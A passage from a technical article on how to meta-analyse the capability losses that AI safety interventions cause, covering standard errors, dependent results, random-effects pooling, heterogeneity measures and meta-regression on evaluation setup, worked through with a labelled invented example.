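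Randomness in training is harder to include in the standard error. If researchers repeat the safety training with another random seed, the new model may be slightly better or worse on many questions at once, and Wang points out that the question-level formula does not capture this. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found more significant differences on one benchmark, and fewer on HellaSwag, than random variation in the questions would produce. If the training seed moves the MMLU score in the example with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the remaining variation between studies falls from 0.51 to 0.31 points. An analyst who ignored the seed would have overestimated that variation.

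Few papers provide the data to correct for this. Tang and Khanna reported single runs in their main tables and repeated one comparison with three seeds. The SimNPO model's overall unlearning score varied only from 0.688 to 0.692, but this score combines forgetting with remaining usefulness on TOFU, so it is weak evidence of how much MMLU or HumanEval scores would vary.

The "±" in a published table is often the standard deviation over repeated runs on the same questions. The standard error for a meta-analysis should also include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In Pape and colleagues' comparison of inference engines, most scores have "±0.00" because all twelve runs gave the same result. A meta-analysis gives more weight to rows with smaller errors, so copying that zero would give the row infinite weight.

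Averaging over repeated runs makes an estimate more precise. For two typical models on HumanEval, Wang puts the paired standard error at about four points with one answer per question, falling to one to two points after averaging many answers. The row should therefore record the number of runs and what varied between them.

### Rows that are not independent

Yin and colleagues' unlearning study would contribute 42 rows to a dataset, one for each of 14 methods at three model sizes. These rows are not independent. All 14 losses for the 8B model are measured from the same original score of 67.0%, so if that score were half a point too high, all 14 losses would be half a point too large.

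The flip rates show how strongly such errors go together. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the flip rates of two methods relative to the original model, and $f_{12}$ the flip rate between the two changed models. For small losses, the covariance of the two estimates is

$$\frac{f_1 + f_2 - f_{12}}{2N}$$

If all three flip rates are 14%, the correlation between the two errors is 0.5, and the average of 14 methods on MMLU has a standard error of 0.23 points. Treating the rows as independent would give a standard error of 0.08, which is far too small.

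Errors in papers from different teams can also be correlated. Many papers use the same few base models, and if one of these is unusually easy to damage, it will raise the capability loss in every paper that uses it. Nearly all use the same benchmarks. If MMLU contains many questions of a kind that safety training harms, every study that uses MMLU will share the error, and adding more of these studies will not reduce it. Teams also reuse their own code and sometimes share members, as the two DirectRefusal studies do.

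When a paper contributes several rows, the simplest approach is to keep one or average them, but this discards information about why results differ. A multilevel model instead estimates variation within and between papers separately. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) uses one for 20 studies of sentiment classification software, each of which contributes one or more accuracy scores. In either case, every row should identify the paper, the research team, the base model, the baseline run and the benchmark.

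### Recording the setup

The remaining columns describe the evaluation setup, so that a later analysis can test whether it explains differences between results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) already provides a shared list of fields in its common format for evaluation results, along with a public database that uses the format. The database keeps conflicting results as separate records. For example, published MMLU scores for the original 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model include 63.7% and 48.8%, a difference that came from the harness.

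The table adapts their fields, and the ones that Pape and colleagues recommend, to capability loss.

| Part of the study | What to record |
|---|---|
| Result | Both scores, number of questions, flip rate or per-item outputs, number of runs and seeds |
| Intervention | Type, strength, base model, effect on safety |
| Source | Who ran the test, and whether the baseline came from the same run or another paper |
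| Prompt | Wording, solved examples, chat template, system prompt |
| Scoring | Harness and version, scoring path, judge, treatment of refusals and unreadable answers |
| Decoding | Temperature, output limit, thinking mode, repetition penalty |
| Software and hardware | Inference engine and version, numerical precision, type of GPU |

Verma would add much more, including the exact build of the engine, the attention program and the order in which requests arrived. Researchers can record all this when they run a new test, but an analyst will almost never find it in a published paper. Recording the random seed is no substitute, because the seed doesn't control rounding differences.

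Even the basic evaluation settings are often missing. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in public records. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of them and the output limit from 95.6%. Where a model's developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings and the outside evaluators' contained 17%. Many of these records come from leaderboards, so research papers may report the settings more often.

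Pape and colleagues used a language model to search more than 35,000 papers from five major conferences between 2023 and 2025, and identified 9,018 that ran open models on the researchers' own systems. Of the 2,257 that provided no code, only 36% named the inference engine. Of the 6,098 with a GitHub repository, 63% had a file describing the software environment, although such files don't always specify exact versions. The survey covers all kinds of machine-learning research, so safety papers could differ.

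There is little evidence on how completely safety research is reported. In a pilot study, Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found complete reporting in one and independent verification in none. The study used one coder, and with a sample of ten, the true rate of complete reporting could be anywhere from 2% to 40%. Standard errors are also scarce in evaluation research more broadly. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

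When a paper doesn't report a setting, the harness's default may not be the value used, because defaults can change between versions and researchers may have forgotten to report a change they made. Batzner and colleagues' format marks an unknown setting as missing instead of assuming a default. An analyst could code settings inferred from the harness separately, then check whether the meta-analysis results change without those rows.

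### Should anyone pool these results?

Ulurmak and Kurban did not calculate a pooled effect in their review because they concluded that an average across studies with different benchmarks, attacks and judges would not be meaningful. They also avoided comparing numbers between papers when a difference in method changed what was being estimated.

This objection also applies to capability loss. Averaging the loss from refusal training, measured on mathematics, with the loss from unlearning, measured on MMLU, does not give the loss from any method that a developer could use. The average would depend mostly on which methods and benchmarks researchers happened to choose. It could also look precise while hiding that one method does no harm and another ruins the model.

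But their review covered much more varied material, from jailbreaks to governance. Changes in accuracy on one named benchmark share a unit and, apart from differences in setup, come from the same test. More importantly, a meta-analysis can estimate the heterogeneity itself as well as the average. In the study of sentiment classifiers, the average accuracy of 80% is not very useful because the studies differ so much. The split in the variation is more informative, with about 71% between studies and 29% within them. For safety interventions, a similar split would show whether losses differ more between papers than between the methods within a paper. If they do, differences in setup are one possible cause.

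That reply works only if the dataset contains enough information to separate the causes of the spread. Papers differ in their base models and training as well as their setups, so a large spread in their results doesn't show which of these is responsible. If most setup fields are missing, an analyst might find that results disagree but be unable to explain why. It therefore makes sense to start with narrow groups, such as one type of intervention on one benchmark, and to report the spread of effects in each group with any average.

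## Pooling results and measuring heterogeneity

Once each row has a capability change $d$ and a standard error, an analyst can estimate the average change and how much the true change varies between studies.

In an invented example, six studies each test the same type of safety intervention on a different base model. The table gives their results in percentage points, with standard errors from the paired formula. The last two columns show each study's weight in two kinds of average.

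| Study | $d$ | SE | Weight, common-effect | Weight, random-effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 35% | 19% |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 20% | 18% |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 13% | 17% |
| 4 | −3.5 | 0.8 | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | +0.6 | 0.6 | 9% | 15% |
| 6 | −1.8 | 0.4 | 20% | 18% |

### Two kinds of average

The common-effect model assumes that the intervention changes capability by the same amount $\mu$ in every study, so that results differ only by chance:

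$$d_i = \mu + e_i, \qquad e_i \sim N(0, \text{SE}_i^2)$$

The best estimate of $\mu$ is then an average that gives study $i$ the weight $w_i = 1/\text{SE}_i^2$:

$$\hat{\mu}_C = \frac{\sum w_i d_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad \text{SE}(\hat{\mu}_C) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i}}$$

The pooled estimate for the six studies is −0.80 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.14 to −0.45. Study 1 has seven times the weight of study 4 because its standard error is much smaller.

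The random-effects model lets the true change differ between studies:

$$d_i = \mu + u_i + e_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the true changes and $\tau^2$ is their variance. The weights become $1/(\text{SE}_i^2 + \tau^2)$, which makes them more equal because the same $\tau^2$ is added to every study's squared standard error. The estimate of $\tau^2$ derived below gives an average of −0.94 points, with an interval from −1.81 to −0.08. The average loss is larger than before mainly because study 4 now has 12% of the weight instead of 5%.

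The common-effect average can summarise only these six studies, while the random-effects average describes a wider population of similar studies. Haghnejad and Farahati (2024), in *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research*, credit this distinction to Hedges and Vevea. A developer needs the random-effects average before applying the method to a new model. But safety papers are not a random sample of that wider population. Researchers mostly test a few popular open models, so the average may not apply to a very different one.

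Sources disagree about how to choose between the common-effect and random-effects models. Haghnejad and Farahati recommend random effects if a statistical test finds heterogeneity and a common effect if it does not. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for medical reviews, says that analysts should never base the choice on such a test. The Cochrane advice seems better for capability loss, because the test often misses real variation when there are few studies, and it is implausible that different AI models would lose exactly the same amount unless the intervention does nothing.

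Choosing the common-effect model by default can make an average look too certain. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* reports on 31 Cochrane reviews that did not use random effects. In 26 of them, the studies showed signs of moderate or large heterogeneity, and the reviewers had not justified their choice of model.

Neither model corrects for a poor evaluation setup. Deeks and colleagues point out that the random-effects average is right only if the studies' biases cancel out, which is unlikely. For example, if low output limits hide part of the loss in most papers, the average will also be too small.

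### Cochran's Q, τ² and I²

Cochran's $Q$ measures each study's distance from the common-effect average in standard errors, then adds up the squares:

$$Q = \sum w_i (d_i - \hat{\mu}_C)^2$$

If the true change were the same in all $k$ studies, $Q$ would be about $k - 1$, its degrees of freedom. With six studies that is 5, but $Q$ is 27.6. Chance alone would produce a value this large about one time in 22,000. Study 4 contributes 11.4 of this. Study 6 is only one point from the average but contributes 6.3 because its standard error is small.

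$Q$ tests whether the true changes differ, but it doesn't show by how much. DerSimonian and Laird's method converts the excess of $Q$ over $k - 1$ into an estimate of $\tau^2$:

$$\hat{\tau}^2 = \max\left\{0, \; \frac{Q - (k-1)}{\sum w_i - \sum w_i^2 / \sum w_i}\right\}$$

The denominator is how much $Q$ rises, on average, for each unit of $\tau^2$. In the example it is 24.8, so $\hat{\tau}^2$ is $22.6/24.8$, or 0.91, and $\hat{\tau}$ is 0.95 points. If the true changes follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of them are within 0.95 points of their average.

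This method is popular because the calculation is simple, but Deeks and colleagues cite simulations in which other estimators did better. Cochrane's software now uses restricted maximum likelihood (REML) by default. REML estimates $\tau^2$ as the value that best fits the differences between studies, allowing for the average also being an estimate. For the six studies, it gives a $\hat{\tau}$ of 1.19, a quarter higher than the simpler method's estimate.

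$I^2$ is the estimated share of the observed variation that chance does not explain:

$$I^2 = \max\left\{0, \; \frac{Q - (k-1)}{Q}\right\}$$

Here it is $22.6/27.6$, or 82%.

Some of this variation may come from the choice of scale. If an intervention lowers the log odds of a correct answer by 0.2 in every model, a model that starts at 50% accuracy would lose 5.0 percentage points, while one that starts at 90% would lose 1.9. The effects would be heterogeneous in percentage points but identical in log odds.

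### Predicting the next study

The interval from −1.81 to −0.08 shows how precisely the six studies locate the average. It does not show the range of losses to expect in individual studies, although readers often take it that way. A prediction interval estimates the range in which the true change of a new, similar study should fall:

$$\hat{\mu}_R \pm t_{k-2} \sqrt{\hat{\tau}^2 + \text{SE}(\hat{\mu}_R)^2}$$

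In this formula, $\hat{\mu}_R$ is the random-effects average and $t_{k-2}$ is the 97.5th percentile of the t-distribution with $k - 2$ degrees of freedom. With four degrees of freedom, $t$ is 2.78, and the interval is

$$-0.94 \pm 2.78\sqrt{0.91 + 0.19} = -3.9 \text{ to } +2.0$$

An average loss of about one point is therefore compatible with a loss of nearly four points in the next study, or a gain of two. That study's measured $d$ could fall outside this range, because it would also include chance error.

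More studies would make the average more precise without making the next result much easier to predict. With 100 studies like these six and the same $\hat{\tau}$, the confidence interval would shrink to about −1.2 to −0.7. The prediction interval would still run from −2.8 to +1.0, because the true changes would differ as much as before. Researchers could narrow it much further only by finding out why the changes differ or by analyzing a more uniform group of studies.

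In *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) suggest also reporting the share of similar studies in which the true effect would exceed a threshold that matters in practice. In one of their medical examples, exercise programmes for people with heart failure improved quality of life by an average of 7.4 points on a 105-point scale. They estimated that the true effect would be a worthwhile benefit, of at least five points, in 65% of similar studies and a harm of at least five points in 3%.

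The same calculation for the six invented studies suggests that about 18% of similar studies would have a true loss of more than two points, while about 20% would have a gain. For a developer who can accept a loss of at most two points, the 18% figure is more useful than the average. But that figure depends heavily on the estimate of $\tau$ and on the assumption that the true changes follow a normal distribution.

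The assumption that effects are normally distributed can fail. In Yin and colleagues' unlearning results for the 8B model, RSNPO lowered the MMLU score far more than any of the other 13 methods did. A normal distribution wide enough to include RSNPO would predict many moderate losses, but the results don't include them.

Analysts also disagree about the degrees of freedom. Siemens and colleagues follow Cochrane's current advice and use $k - 1$, which gives an interval of −3.6 to +1.8 in the example. One reason for using $k - 1$ is that, when $\hat{\tau}$ is zero, the prediction interval matches the confidence interval for the average calculated with the same t-distribution. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that the older choice of $k - 2$ has no convincing theoretical basis. The difference between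 the two choices is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Mátrai and colleagues simulated thousands of meta-analyses to see how much of the true distribution each 95% prediction interval contained. In a case with seven studies and an average $I^2$ of about 71%, intervals of this type contained only 80% to 90% of the true effects on average, although the median interval contained 98% or 99%. Most intervals were too wide, and a minority were far too narrow. An analyst with one set of studies can't tell whether their interval is too wide or too narrow, so the range from −3.9 to +2.0 is best treated as a rough indication.

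### Why a high I² can be misleading

$I^2$ compares the true variation with chance error, so it can be high either because the true changes differ a lot or because the standard errors are small. If all the studies have the same standard error, $I^2$ is approximately

$$I^2 \approx \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

The next table applies this formula to benchmarks of different sizes. In all but the last row, $\tau$ is 0.3 points, so about 95% of true changes are within 0.6 points of the average, a difference few developers would care about.

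| Test | Flip rate | SE | $\tau$ | $I^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (164 questions) | 14% | 2.92 | 0.3 | 1% |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 14% | 1.03 | 0.3 | 8% |
| MMLU (14,042) | 14% | 0.32 | 0.3 | 47% |
| MMLU | 1% | 0.08 | 0.3 | 93% |
| A set of 100,000 questions | 1% | 0.03 | 0.3 | 99% |
| HumanEval | 14% | 2.92 | 3.0 | 51% |

Across rows with the same negligible variation in the true changes, $I^2$ ranges from 1% to 99%. A flip rate of 1% would be realistic only for an intervention that hardly changes the model's answers, but in that case a high $I^2$ could cause needless alarm. $I^2$ can also give false reassurance. It is almost the same in the third and last rows, although the true changes vary ten times as much in the HumanEval case.

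This problem is well known in medicine. *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead* (Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2008) started with 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, which had an $I^2$ of 19%. It simulated the same trials with more patients while keeping the true variation between trials constant. With 64 times as many patients, $I^2$ rose to 96%. The estimates of $\tau^2$ varied randomly and showed no such trend.

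*An alternative measure for quantifying the heterogeneity in meta-analysis* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example. Three populations have averages of −0.05, 0 and 0.05, each with a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap almost completely. Sampling 400 people from each gives an expected $I^2$ of about 50%, and sampling 4,000 gives 91%.

They propose replacing the chance error in the formula with the variation between individuals, which doesn't depend on sample size. In their example, the new measure is about 0.25% however many people take part. This measure would be less useful for benchmarks, where the "individuals" are questions. With a flip rate of 14%, even a serious $\tau$ of three points would give a value of only 0.6%, because answers to single questions vary so much.

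$I^2$ has some advantages. It doesn't automatically grow with the number of studies, and an analyst can compare it between meta-analyses that use different scales, whereas a $\tau$ in percentage points is not comparable with a $\tau$ in log odds. It is also a reasonable way to judge how much of the scatter in a particular set of results is due to chance. But analysts should not use it to decide whether the studies are similar enough to pool. Deeks and colleagues give a rough guide in which values from 75% to 100% mean "considerable" heterogeneity, but they warn that such thresholds can mislead. Two of the harmless cases in the table would fall in that range.

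Rücker and colleagues recommend judging heterogeneity by $\tau$ and suggest that reviewers decide in advance how much variation would matter. For capability loss, an analyst might decide that a $\tau$ below half a point is unimportant and that a $\tau$ above two points makes the average nearly useless. The right limits depend on how much capability developers are willing to give up.

### Estimating τ from a few studies

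Six studies provide very little information about a variance. The Q-profile method can measure this uncertainty by keeping every value of $\tau^2$ that is reasonably consistent with the data. For the example, it gives a 95% interval for $\tau$ from about 0.6 to 3.5 points. The intervention's effect is fairly consistent across studies at the lower end of that interval, but at the upper end one study's results would be almost no guide to another's.

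A single paper can also change the estimate considerably. Without study 4, $\hat{\tau}$ falls from 0.95 to 0.71, and the random-effects average loss falls from 0.94 to 0.60 points. Deeks and colleagues advise against removing a study just because its result is unusual, since one can nearly always find some feature that sets it apart. They recommend reporting the analysis with and without the study.

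The uncertainty in $\tau$ also affects the confidence interval for the average. The interval from −1.81 to −0.08 treats the estimate of $\tau$ as exact, and so is probably too narrow. A common correction, by Hartung and Knapp, multiplies the squared standard error of the average by

$$q = \frac{1}{k-1} \sum \frac{(d_i - \hat{\mu}_R)^2}{\text{SE}_i^2 + \hat{\tau}^2}$$

and uses the t-distribution with $k - 1$ degrees of freedom. Here $q$ is 1.54.

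| Method | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DerSimonian–Laird, normal distribution | −0.94 | −1.81 to −0.08 |
| REML, normal distribution | −0.97 | −2.00 to +0.07 |
| DerSimonian–Laird, Hartung–Knapp correction | −0.94 | −2.35 to +0.46 |

The averages hardly differ, but only the first interval excludes zero. One paper could therefore report a statistically significant average loss while another, using the same six results, reports no significant loss. Deeks and colleagues prefer the Hartung–Knapp interval when there are more than two studies and $\hat{\tau}$ is above zero, although it can be much too wide with only two or three studies. The analyst should choose a method before seeing the results.

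Small meta-analyses are common even in medicine. According to *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses*, surveys of the Cochrane Library found medians of three, six and seven studies per meta-analysis. Narrow groups of safety papers, such as those testing one method on one benchmark, would often be just as small. With so few studies, $\hat{\tau}$ can be zero by chance even when the true changes differ. The random-effects average then equals the common-effect average, and the prediction interval becomes too narrow. A $\hat{\tau}$ of zero from four papers is therefore weak evidence that a method has a consistent effect.

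### Several results from one paper

The six invented studies contributed one result each, but real papers often report many. The usual multilevel model for such data has three levels. For result $i$ in paper $j$,

$$d_{ij} = \mu + u_j + v_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

The term $u_j$ is what all of a paper's results share, such as the effect of its evaluation setup. The term $v_{ij}$ is how much one result's true change differs from those in the paper's other results, for instance because it concerns a different method. The term $e_{ij}$ is chance error. The model estimates separate variances for $u_j$ and $v_{ij}$.

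Suppose that six papers report seven results each, with a standard deviation of 1 point between papers and 0.6 within them, and a standard error of 0.3 for each result. The standard error of the overall average is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2}{6} + \frac{0.6^2}{42} + \frac{0.3^2}{42}} = 0.42 \text{ points}$$

Treating the 42 results as independent would give 0.19. Ten times as many results from the same six papers would reduce the correct value only to 0.41, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having so few papers.

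The basic three-level model assumes that the chance errors $e_{ij}$ are independent. Cheung (2019), in *A Guide to Conducting a Meta-Analysis with Non-Independent Effect Sizes*, explains that this assumption suits studies in which each result comes from different participants. Papers like Yin and colleagues' do not meet this condition, because their methods share a baseline and a set of questions. A multivariate model can include the covariances between those errors, but papers rarely report the flip rates needed to calculate them.

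Robust standard errors avoid the need for these covariances. The analyst first calculates a weighted average as usual, and then finds $r_{ij}$, the difference between each result and that average. In its basic form, the robust standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_j \left(\sum_i w_{ij} r_{ij}\right)^2}}{\sum_j \sum_i w_{ij}}$$

The formula adds up a paper's differences from the average before squaring the total. Results that are all below the average therefore raise the standard error, while results on both sides partly cancel. This allows for dependence within a paper without a model of its cause. *robumeta* (2015) describes software for this method, which Hedges, Tipton and Johnson introduced in 2010.

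The basic formula works well only with many papers. *Cluster-Robust Estimators for Bivariate Mixed-Effects Meta-Regression* (Welz, Viechtbauer and Pauly, 2022) warns that even improved versions can produce too many false positives when there are few studies, and proposes two further corrections. The formula also treats separate papers as independent. If several papers come from one team, the analyst should group the results by team, which leaves even fewer groups.

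Cheung points out that a three-level model separates the variation between papers from the variation within them, which robust standard errors do not do. An analyst can combine the approaches by fitting a three-level model and calculating robust standard errors for the average it estimates.

*A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models*, the study of sentiment classifiers mentioned earlier, applies a three-level model to 195 accuracy scores from 20 studies published in 2022. Each study contributed 2 to 39 scores for classifiers that sort tweets by the opinion or emotion they express. None of the classifiers was a large language model.

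$Q$ was 518,042, whereas chance alone would give about 194. About 71% of the variation was between studies and 29% was within them, so almost none was due to chance. That share is so small partly because the test sets were large, as in the MMLU examples, but the true accuracies also varied widely. The average accuracy was 80%, with a confidence interval from 75% to 85%. The estimated variances imply that about 95% of true accuracies would lie between 49% and 98%.

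The paper cites an earlier meta-analysis of 217 publications that found a similar average of 78%, so the average seems fairly stable. Twelve recorded features, including the type of classifier and the number of sentiment categories, explained about a third of the variation between studies. That share is uncertain because the model had 29 coefficients and was fitted to data from only 20 studies.

The 71% to 29% split may not hold for safety interventions. The sentiment studies used different tweets, languages and numbers of categories, all of which can affect raw accuracy. A before-and-after comparison on one benchmark removes much of that variation, so capability changes should differ less between papers than the accuracies did.

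## Testing whether setup explains the differences between studies

An estimate of $\tau$ shows how much the true capability changes differ between studies, but not why. If the evaluation setup is part of the reason, studies with similar setups should agree more closely with each other than with other studies. Subgroup analysis and meta-regression test this using moderators, which are recorded features of the studies, such as the scoring path.

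### Comparing two groups of studies

Suppose studies 1, 3 and 5 of the six invented studies compared the probabilities of the answer options, while studies 2, 4 and 6 scored generated answers. A subgroup analysis pools each group separately.

| Scoring path | Results | Common-effect mean | SE | $Q$ within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option probabilities (1, 3, 5) | −0.3, −0.2, +0.6 | −0.14 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
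| Generated answers (2, 4, 6) | −1.0, −3.5, −1.8 | −1.63 | 0.27 | 8.1 |

The measured loss is about 1.5 points larger with generated answers. Apart from rounding, the total $Q$ of 27.6 is the sum of the two values in the table and a between-group $Q$ of 17.6. If the groups had the same mean, the between-group $Q$, which has one degree of freedom, would average about 1 and would reach 17.6 or more only about once in 37,000 times.

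That figure greatly overstates the evidence, because the test assumes that all studies in a group have the same true change. The three studies with generated answers don't fit this assumption, since their $Q$ is 8.1, compared with an expected value of 2. Something other than the scoring path makes their results differ, so the group's average depends on which studies it includes.

If the scoring path had no effect and the true changes within each group had a standard deviation of 0.57 points, the value estimated below, the common-effect test would still find a "significant" difference at the 5% level about 28% of the time. Deeks and colleagues prefer tests based on random effects for this reason. They also warn against comparing significance within the groups, since a loss may be significant in one group and not in the other only because the second group contains less data.

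### Meta-regression

Meta-regression makes the same comparison in a single model and allows for other differences between studies:

$$d_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + u_i + e_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \tau^2_{\text{res}}), \quad e_i \sim N(0, \text{SE}_i^2)$$

Here $x_i$ is 0 for a study that used option probabilities and 1 for a study that scored generated answers. The average change in the first group is $\beta_0$, and the second group's average minus the first's is $\beta_1$. A numerical moderator such as model size can replace $x_i$, and each further moderator adds a coefficient.

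The term $u_i$ is the part of a study's true change that the moderator doesn't predict, and its variance, $\tau^2_{\text{res}}$, is the leftover heterogeneity. Applying the earlier method for estimating $\tau^2$ to the two within-group $Q$ values gives an estimate of 0.33 for $\tau^2_{\text{res}}$, so $\tau_{\text{res}}$ is 0.57 points. The estimate of $\tau^2$ without a moderator was 0.91, so the scoring path appears to explain $1 - 0.33/0.91$, or 64%, of the variance between studies.

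Harbord and Higgins (2008), in *Meta-regression in Stata*, call this share the adjusted $R^2$. A second figure, $I^2_{\text{res}}$, is the share of the remaining scatter that chance does not explain, which is 60% here. The estimate of $\beta_1$ is −1.79 points, but its uncertainty depends heavily on the test:

| Test of the scoring path | Difference | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-effect | −1.50 | −2.19 to −0.80 | 0.00003 |
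| Random-effects, normal distribution | −1.79 | −2.99 to −0.59 | 0.004 |
| Random-effects, Knapp–Hartung correction | −1.79 | −3.71 to +0.13 | 0.06 |
| Permutation | – | – | at least 0.10 |

The Knapp–Hartung correction is the regression version of the correction used earlier for the average. A permutation test shuffles the moderator's labels among the studies and counts how often the shuffled labels fit as well as the real ones. There are only 20 ways to divide six studies into two labelled groups of three, so a two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/20. In the example, the three largest losses are all in the same group, and the p-value is still 0.10.

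*A Comparison of Procedures to Test for Moderators in Mixed-Effects Meta-Regression Models* (Viechtbauer, López-López and colleagues, 2015) simulated meta-analyses with 5 to 80 studies. The standard test, which uses a normal distribution, usually gave too many false positives. Of the methods compared, only the Knapp–Hartung and permutation tests kept the false positive rate close to 5% in all conditions.

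An analyst could also fit a separate random-effects model to each group and compare the two averages. The metafor Package's *Comparing Estimates of Independent Meta-Analyses or Subgroups* describes both approaches as conceptually very similar. In the example, separate models estimate $\tau$ as zero in one group and 0.86 points in the other. Neither estimate is reliable with three studies per group, so it is safer to use the same $\tau$ for both. Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies, so a real analysis of six papers should probably only describe the two groups.

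### Choosing moderators in advance

Medical statisticians distinguish prognostic factors, which predict how patients will fare, from effect modifiers, which change how well a treatment works. Smoking, for example, predicts early death but may not change how well a particular drug works. In an evaluation setup, a poor prompt that lowers both scores by ten points is prognostic and cancels out of $d$. A setup feature is a good moderator only if there is reason to think it affects the model's score differently before and after the intervention.

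| Moderator | Why the measured loss might depend on it |
|---|---|
| Scoring path | Letter probabilities can hide refusals and damaged text |
| Prompt and solved examples | Training can tie a model's answers to one format |
| Reasoning on or off | Training on short refusals may shorten reasoning, which matters less if the model answers immediately |
| Inference engine | A default setting can lower the score of only one of the two models |
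| Benchmark | The same safety training can cost far more on one benchmark than on another |
| Model size | Some unlearning methods did far more damage at one size than at another |
| Kind of intervention | Refusal training and unlearning change different things |
| Who ran the test | A method's authors may favour a setup that shows a small loss, and outsiders may apply the method badly |

The last three are not part of the setup, but leaving them out could make their effects look like effects of the setup. If there are only enough papers to test two moderators, scoring path and benchmark seem the best choices, because papers usually report them and earlier results suggest that both can have large effects. The analyst should write down the list of moderators and the coding rules before looking at the losses. Deeks and colleagues allow later additions if outside evidence justifies them and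 the report labels them as later additions.

The original model's score is difficult to use as a moderator, even though every paper reports it, because it is also part of $d$. If the original model scores too high by chance, the loss will look too large, which creates a false link between high starting scores and large losses. Correcting for this requires special methods.

A moderator also has to vary across studies. *Combining treatment effects from mixed populations in meta-analysis* notes that a meta-regression is easier to interpret when the studies cover a wide range of the moderator's values. If nearly all the studies use temperature zero for decoding, their results provide almost no information about the effect of temperature.

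### When laboratories choose everything together

The main weakness of these methods is that the setup varies together with the model and the safety method, because researchers don't choose setups at random. A laboratory that works on reasoning models is likely to score generated answers and use mathematics benchmarks, while one that works on unlearning may use smaller chat models and MMLU.

Suppose studies 1, 3 and 5 used ordinary chat models and studies 2, 4 and 6 used reasoning models. The column of zeros and ones for reasoning would then be identical to the one for scoring path. A regression on either moderator alone would give the same estimate, −1.79 points, and the same share of variance explained. A regression on both would have no unique solution, because any two effects that sum to −1.79 fit equally well. For example, the effects of scoring path and reasoning could be −1.79 and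 zero, zero and −1.79, or +1 and −2.79.

If one study broke the pattern, the software would produce separate estimates, but they would depend almost entirely on that study. Collecting more papers doesn't help if they follow the same pattern. Deeks and colleagues give a medical example in which the success of bone marrow transplants seems to depend on the donor sibling's age. The patient's own age probably explains this, since siblings tend to be close in age.

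Before any regression, a table of how many papers fall into each combination of moderators will show which moderators are hardest to separate. In the published losses described earlier, the kind of intervention and the benchmark mostly vary together.

### Contrasts inside one paper

Researchers can avoid much of this confounding by testing the same pair of models in two setups. For paper $j$, the contrast between scoring paths is

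$$c_j = d_{j,\text{generated}} - d_{j,\text{options}}$$

The two values of $d$ share the models, the intervention, the team and the questions, so none of these can explain a difference between them. An analyst can pool such differences like any other effect. The standard error of each difference should come from per-item outputs, because the two values of $d$ have correlated errors.

Suppose that the teams behind studies 2, 4 and 6 also scored their models with option probabilities:

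| Study | $d$, generated answers | $d$, option probabilities | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| 4 | −3.5 | −3.1 | −0.4 |
| 6 | −1.8 | −1.5 | −0.3 |

The contrast averages only −0.3 points in these three papers, compared with −1.79 in the comparison between papers. On that estimate, changing the scoring path would remove about a sixth of the apparent effect. The rest would have to come from chance or from another difference between the two groups of papers, such as the use of reasoning models.

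Comparisons across trials and within trials can give opposite results. Fisher, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analytical methods to identify who benefits most from treatments*, reanalysed trials of sending stroke patients home early with support. Early discharge shortened hospital stays, and across trials the reduction was smaller where more patients had a carer (p < 0.001). But within trials, patients with a carer seemed to have the larger reduction (p = 0.077). A common analysis that combines both kinds of evidence found no clear difference (p = 0.39).

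Fisher and colleagues recommend using only the comparisons within trials, which discards some data. In one trial, every patient had a carer, so it offered no comparison between patients with and without one. A paper that uses a single setup would drop out for the same reason. When they reanalysed 31 such questions, the mixed method gave a significant result for 16% and the within-trial method for 6%. The mixed method's greater statistical power and bias could each explain some of that gap.

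For capability loss, contrasts within a paper should count for more than comparisons between papers, even if they come from far fewer papers. They still apply only to the kinds of models and interventions those papers tested. A team could also implement one of its two setups badly, and the contrast would not reveal this.

### From study averages to single models

Meta-regression on paper averages can also give the wrong answer about individual models. Suppose one paper reports losses of 2 points for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1 point for one with 3 billion. A second reports losses of 4 and 3 points at 7 and 14 billion, and a third reports 6 and 5 points at 32 and 70 billion. In every paper, the larger model loses one point less than the smaller one. But the average losses are 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5 points, so a regression on averages would show losses rising with model size. This could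 happen if the teams with larger models also used stronger safety training.

Statisticians call this aggregation bias, and having a separate row for each model does not by itself remove it. In *Examining covariate-specific treatment effects in individual participant data meta-analysis*, Siegel, Koopmeiners and colleagues (2025) simulated five trials of a COVID-19 treatment with 100,000 patients each. The treatment's effect did not depend on whether patients already had antibodies in any of the trials, but trials with more antibody-positive patients had weaker treatment effects overall. When they fitted one statistical model to all the patients, the treatment appeared to work better in people without antibodies.

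The remedy is to give the two kinds of evidence separate coefficients. If $x_{ij}$ is the moderator for result $i$ in paper $j$, and $\bar{x}_j$ is its average in that paper, the three-level model becomes

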